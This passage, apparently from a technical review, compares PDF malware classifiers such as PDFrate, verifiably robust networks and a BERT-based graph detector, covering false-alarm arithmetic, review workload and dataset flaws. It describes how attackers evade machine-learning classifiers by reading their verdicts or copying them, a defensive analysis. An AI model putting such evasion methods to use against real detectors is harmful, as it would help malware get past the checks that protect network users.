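EvadeHC outperformed EvadeML even though it used only the verdicts and EvadeML used the scores. Hiding the scores is therefore not enough to protect the ensemble, and a visible "uncertain" verdict could help the attacker further. An attacker who sees a file change from "malicious" to "uncertain" learns that the edits are working, whereas two verdicts would reveal only whether the file had passed. An operator could avoid this by giving outsiders the same response for uncertain and malicious files.

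Successful searches usually submit hundreds of related files, so the researchers propose another defense, in which the classifier records past submissions and looks for clusters of similar ones. This would work only while the attacker has to query the defender's own system. PDFrate's features and one of its training sets are public, and an attacker who builds a close copy can run the whole search on it and submit only the finished file.

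## False alarms and review work on ordinary documents

How far an operator can trust a classifier's alarms depends on how rare malware is in the traffic, as well as on the false positive rate (FPR). If p is the share of files that are malicious, D the share of those that the classifier detects, and F the FPR, then the share of alarms that are real is

p × D / (p × D + (1 − p) × F)

If a classifier detects all malware and has an FPR of 1.89%, 98% of its alarms are real on a test set with equal numbers of malicious and benign files. If only 0.27% of files are malicious, 13% of its alarms are real. Chen and colleagues cite the base-rate fallacy, which is judging alarms by the error rate without considering how rare malware is, as their reason for keeping the FPR low. When 0.27% of files are malicious, any classifier with an FPR above about 0.27% raises more false alarms than real ones, even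 if it detects all malware.

The share of malicious PDFs differs from place to place. *RIT-PDFMal-2026* (Alani and Damiani, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Nissim and colleagues, who inspected about 2 million PDFs from a search engine for scientific papers and found about 2% of them malicious. At that share, roughly half of the same classifier's alarms would be real.

### PDFrate on documents from a network

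The 0.27% comes from Smutz and Stavrou, who collected 110,000 PDFs from a monitor that recorded web and email traffic. They randomly set aside 100,000 for evaluation, of which 273 were malicious, and kept 10,000 for retraining, of which 24 were malicious. They labeled the files by scanning them with many antivirus engines months after collection, which gave the engines time to catch up with new malware. Malware that every engine still missed would count as benign, so a few of the false alarms below could be correct detections.

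The table shows the results for both versions of PDFrate on the evaluation files, with the usual uncertain band of 25% to 75%.

| | University version | Contagio version |
|---|---|---|
| Benign files called malicious | 55 | 40 |
| Benign files called uncertain | 455 | 1,611 |
| Malicious files called malicious | 273 | 254 |
| Malicious files called uncertain | 0 | 19 |
| Files to review in total | 783 | 1,924 |
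| Share of reviewed files that are malicious | 35% | 14% |

An operator who reviews every file labeled malicious or uncertain finds all 273 malicious ones with either version, but the Contagio version requires about two and a half times as many reviews. At ten minutes per review, the work would take about 130 hours with the University version and 320 with the Contagio version. The University version had the advantage of a much larger training set, but that set is private, so outsiders cannot check whether any of its documents also appear in the evaluation set.

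A simple majority vote would also have found all 273 malicious files, with only 423 alarms from the University version and 516 from the Contagio version. The extra reviews on this traffic were all of benign files that scored between 25% and 50%, so an operator would accept them only as protection against evasive files, which mostly scored in that range in the replays.

The amount of review work this protection creates depends on the agreement threshold. For each threshold, the table shows how many benign files need review with the University version and how many of 100 full-knowledge mimicry files still pass as benign. Most of the counts are approximate because Smutz and Stavrou give the benign results as percentages.

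| Agreement threshold | Benign files to review | Mimicry files that pass |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertain outcome | 150 | 84 |
| 0.3 | 340 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 510 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 1,290 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 3,010 | 0 |

The first 190 additional reviews stop 72 of the 84 evasive files. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 adds about 780 reviews to stop the last 7.

In their conclusion, Smutz and Stavrou write that only 0.2% of the documents were uncertain, but the figures in their tables are 0.46% for the University version and 1.63% for the Contagio version. The 0.2% and the detection and false positive rates in the same passage match the results for the Contagio version after retraining on all 10,000 documents set aside for that purpose. An operator who installs either version without retraining should expect more uncertain files.

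### Retraining on the files that need review

Reviewing files also produces reliable labels, which an operator can use to improve the classifier. To simulate this, Smutz and Stavrou ran the Contagio version on the 10,000 retraining documents, and 200 scored above 25%. They added these 200, with the correct labels, to the original 10,000 training files and compared the result with adding random selections or the whole retraining set.

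| Documents added | Benign files to review | Malicious files scoring 25–50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,651 | 0 |
| 2,500 at random | 395 | 14 |
| 5,000 at random | 283 | 14 |
| 7,500 at random | 225 | 14 |
| The 200 flagged files | 221 | 14 |
| All 10,000 | 187 | 14 |

Adding the 200 flagged files to the training data worked about as well as adding 7,500 random ones, and nearly as well as adding all 10,000. It reduced the number of files to review from 1,924 to 494, and more than half of those 494 were malicious. The retrained classifier also sent fewer than half as many benign files to review as the University version did.

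The retraining set contained only 24 malicious files, so at least 176 of the 200 files were benign. Most of the improvement probably came from learning what harmless documents on this network look like. A classifier retrained on one network's documents might do worse on another's.

Retraining also lowered the scores of some malicious files. The original Contagio version had scored all 273 malicious evaluation files above 50%, but each retrained version scored 14 of them slightly below. Smutz and Stavrou consider this harmless because those files had been close to 50% before and an operator would still review them. However, an operator who relied on a majority vote would now miss 5% of the malware. Smutz and Stavrou do not report replaying the evasive files against the retrained versions, so it is unclear whether reducing false alarms also weakened protection against evasion.

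Smutz and Stavrou write that a majority vote would have missed 14 malicious files among the 200 flagged ones. This is hard to explain, because the same classifier missed none of the 273 malicious files in the evaluation set, and a random split would hardly ever put all 14 in the much smaller retraining set.

The method can correct only the mistakes that reach a reviewer. Malware that most trees confidently classify as benign doesn't enter the review queue, so it isn't added to the training data. Smutz and Stavrou also note that an attacker could more easily predict which files will be added than if they were selected at random. They see no obvious way to exploit this, but would consider any such attack important.

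### The same traffic with verifiably trained networks

Applying the false positive rates of Chen and colleagues' networks to the 99,727 benign files in Smutz and Stavrou's evaluation set gives a rough estimate of the number of false alarms. The rates and the files come from different collections, and the estimate assumes that each network would detect all 273 malicious files.

| Network | FPR on Contagio | False alarms expected | Share of alarms that are real |
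|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 70 | 80% |
| Robust A+B | 0.56% | 558 | 33% |
| Robust A+B+E | 1.89% | 1,885 | 13% |

The rates are imprecise. The ordinary network's 0.07% comes from only two falsely flagged files, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 0.27%, or about 10 to 270 false alarms per 100,000 benign files.

On these figures, Robust A+B would flag about as many harmless documents as the University version of PDFrate sends to review. But an operator who blocks every file classified as malicious would block 558 harmless documents with Robust A+B and 55 with PDFrate, which would leave another 455 for review.

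### A classifier that follows references between objects

*Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, a newer paper, tests two hardened classifiers and its own graph-based detector on documents from outside Contagio. The detector borrows a method from the analysis of executable programs, where researchers split a program into blocks of instructions and map how control passes between them. It treats the objects in a PDF as blocks and the references between objects as jumps between blocks.

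A parser called Poir translates every object into short lines with four fields: the object's number, the name of an entry, the type of its value and the value itself. An /OpenAction entry that leads to a script in object 5 might become:

```
1-0, /OpenAction, dict, <Blank>
1-0, /OpenAction/JS, ref, 5-0
1-0, /OpenAction/S, name, /JavaScript
```

These lines form the intermediate representation. To keep the vocabulary manageable, the software then joins each entry's name and type into one word and drops all values except references, which it uses to link the objects into an object reference graph.

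The best-performing version that can run locally uses BERT, a type of language model, to turn each object's words into a list of 512 numbers. The researchers trained BERT on two tasks that require no malware labels. It had to fill in hidden words, and to predict whether one object refers to another. A graph isomorphism network, which is a neural network for graphs, then combines the objects. In each of its two layers, every object v gets a new list of numbers:

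new h_v = MLP((1 + ε) × h_v + Σ h_u)

Here h_v is the object's current list, the sum covers the objects u linked to it, ε is a learned weight, and MLP is a small neural network. An object's numbers therefore reflect the objects around it as well as its own content. The classifier uses these numbers to label the whole document.

Poir also addresses files that a classifier cannot read, which create review work that false positive rates don't count. On about 65,000 PDFs, six other parsers each failed on between 238 and 5,971 files, while Poir finished every file. Poppler, the parser Hidost uses, failed on 632, or about 1%. That share would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, because about half of these files were malicious and malware is more often malformed. Poir may also finish a file without interpreting it as a PDF reader would.

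### The claim of a 71-fold difference

The researchers trained their classifiers on part of a baseline dataset, Contagio, and tested them on the rest. They also tested them on an extended dataset of 21,000 malicious files from a 2022 collection and 24,000 benign files from the internet, including bills, books and interactive forms. For comparison, they ran the classifiers released by Tong and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues without retraining them. The table shows the results.

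| Classifier | FPR, baseline | FPR, extended | Malware detected, extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, conserved features | 4.96% | 12.59% | 97.31% |
| Chen and colleagues, Robust A+B+E | 1.89% | 25.28% | 97.04% |
| BERT trained on 20,000 PDFs | 0.11% | 8.60% | 97.82% |
| BERT trained on 65,000 PDFs | 0.07% | 4.77% | 98.14% |

The version of BERT trained on 65,000 PDFs reached an accuracy of 99.93% on the baseline dataset and 96.62% on the extended one. According to the paper, classifiers of comparable robustness have a false positive rate 71 times as high. That ratio holds only for the conserved-feature classifier on the baseline dataset, where its rate is 4.96% and the BERT version's is 0.07%, a ratio of about 71. Robust A+B+E's rate on that dataset is 27 times the BERT version's. The gaps are smaller on the extended dataset, where the conserved-feature classifier's rate is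 2.6 times as high as the BERT version's and Robust A+B+E's is 5.3 times as high.

Even the smaller advantage may be overstated, because the researchers trained BERT on 65,000 PDFs that combined the baseline and extended datasets. The language model had therefore already processed many of the files later used to test the classifier. This training used no labels, but the model could still learn which names and references occur in those documents. The version trained on 20,000 PDFs avoids this problem, and its FPR on the extended dataset is 8.60%.

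An FPR of 4.77% would still be too high for most networks. Applied to the 99,727 benign files from Smutz and Stavrou's traffic, it gives about 4,760 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 19 would be real. Robust A+B+E would flag about 25,200 harmless documents, compared with 1,885 at its Contagio rate. These estimates again apply rates from one dataset to files from another. The rates could be lower for everyday office documents, because the extended dataset may be unusually difficult. Its benign files include test files, and one of its sources is a collection that the PDF Association, an industry group, calls a "stressful" corpus.

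The robustness part of the claim is based on four attacks. The gradient and genetic attacks changed the links between objects, and the genetic one could also add and remove objects. Against these attacks, with up to 1,000 changes or queries, the 65,000-PDF version still classified 98% and 99% of files correctly, respectively. A third attack added random noise to the numbers that describe the most connected objects, and the classifier was still correct on every file. Only the fourth attack, reverse mimicry, produced actual PDFs, and the classifier detected them all.

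The gradient and genetic attacks were adaptive only in that they used the classifier's gradients or scores, and reverse mimicry was not adaptive. The study did not test an attacker who edits working malware in response to this detector's verdicts, as EvadeML does. The comparison therefore leaves out an attack that Tong and colleagues' classifier had handled well in their own tests.

Another of the study's experiments shows that ordinary accuracy reveals little about evasion. When the researchers removed the graph and instead averaged the numbers for all the objects, accuracy on the extended dataset fell only from 96.62% to 96.10%, but detection of reverse mimicry files fell from 100% to zero. A version using OpenAI's text-embedding-3 in place of BERT had a lower FPR on the extended dataset, 3.58%, but caught at most about a third of the reverse mimicry files.

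### What old collections hide

Contagio is an easy test even without evasion. Alani and Damiani report that the developers of Evasive-PDFMal2022, a dataset meant to be harder, found that 44% of Contagio's entries were duplicates and that 74% of its malicious files relied only on JavaScript and /OpenAction. If copies of a file are in both the training and test data, a classifier can score well by recognizing files it has already seen. *CIC-Trap4Phish* (2026) reports that the same developers' model was 99.89% accurate on Contagio and 98.69% accurate on Evasive-PDFMal2022, where its error rate was about twelve times as high.

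Benign files seem to be a large part of the problem for hardened classifiers. On the extended dataset, both older classifiers still detected about 97% of malware, but their false positive rates rose steeply. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* attributes this to benign PDFs changing faster than malicious ones. *Detecting malicious PDF using CNN* (2020) had assumed that benign PDFs would change much more slowly than malicious ones, so its developers ordered the malicious files by date but did not record dates for the benign ones.

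The newer results suggest that assumption is risky, but they do not show how much of the change is due to time. The benign files in the extended dataset are newer than Contagio's, but they also come from different sources. A classifier could misclassify government documents and interactive forms because its training data contained few of them, whatever their age. Separating the two causes would require benign files from the same source in successive years.

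Malicious PDFs have also changed in ways that collections of old exploits don't reflect. *From Attachments to SEO* (2023) examined 176,208 PDFs supplied by the security companies Cisco and InQuest between December 2020 and June 2021. InQuest selected files for signs of trouble, such as a phishing tag or a detection by at least one antivirus engine. Even so, only 440 of the 176,208 files, about 0.25%, had tags indicating exploit code or malware. The study is mainly about clickbait PDFs, which try to make the reader follow a link.

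A 2025 report by the security company Kaspersky, summarized by Alani and Damiani, describes similar lures, including fake "I am not a robot" checks and still images made to look like videos. A PDF with such a lure can do harm through a link, without a script or an exploit. A classifier trained to find exploits may miss it, and the sandbox check used in the evasion experiments would not identify it as malicious. Exploits have not disappeared, however, and Alani and Damiani also mention a 2025 flaw in Google Chrome's PDF viewer.

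Most newer collections are a poor guide to false alarms in ordinary traffic. Alani and Damiani gathered 11,102 malicious files that users and other sources had submitted to VirusTotal from 2017 to 2025, along with 13,235 benign files from the web. They chose benign files between 25 kilobytes and 1.5 megabytes to match the sizes of the malicious ones, which leaves out many long reports and scanned documents. *PDFInspect* (2026) uses 262,113 PDFs, about half of them malicious. Researchers can still measure a false positive rate on a balanced test set, but accuracy on such a set is little help in predicting how many alarms an operator would have to check.

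The same caution applies to the 99.54% accuracy that *VAPD* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2025) reports for a detector trained only on benign PDFs. The detector learns to reconstruct benign documents and flags those it reconstructs badly. If half of the test files were benign, its FPR could be anywhere from zero to 0.92%, or up to about 900 false alarms on Smutz and Stavrou's traffic. The detector may also flag new kinds of harmless files, since these could be as hard to reconstruct as malware.

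The dates of the files used in an evaluation also affect its results. *TESSERACT* (2024) found that the performance of well-known Android malware detectors can fall by up to 50% when an evaluation uses realistic dates and proportions of malware. The study also applied its approach to PDFs, but recent work on how PDF detectors age can still depend on very old data. The PDF files in *ADAPT* (2025), a study of changing malware, all date from a few weeks in autumn 2012. The paper notes that they show less change than its Android and Windows data because the period is so short.

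*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) offers a better basis for such tests. The team collected 500 malicious and 500 benign PDFs for each of 64 weeks from September 2023 to December 2024, and removed near-duplicates within each week. The first 52 weeks are for training and the last 12 for testing, so a classifier is always tested on newer files than it was trained on. A separate challenge set includes about 800 malicious PDFs that none of VirusTotal's roughly 70 antivirus products detected at first. These evasive files come from actual circulation, but their makers were trying to avoid antivirus products rather than the classifiers discussed here.

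The dataset's benign files are still easier to classify than an operator's because of how they were labeled. Joyce and colleagues call a file benign only if no antivirus product detects it after at least 30 days, and malicious only if at least five unrelated products do. They discard everything in between. The test therefore omits harmless documents that one or two products wrongly flag, which are probably among the most likely to cause false alarms in practice.
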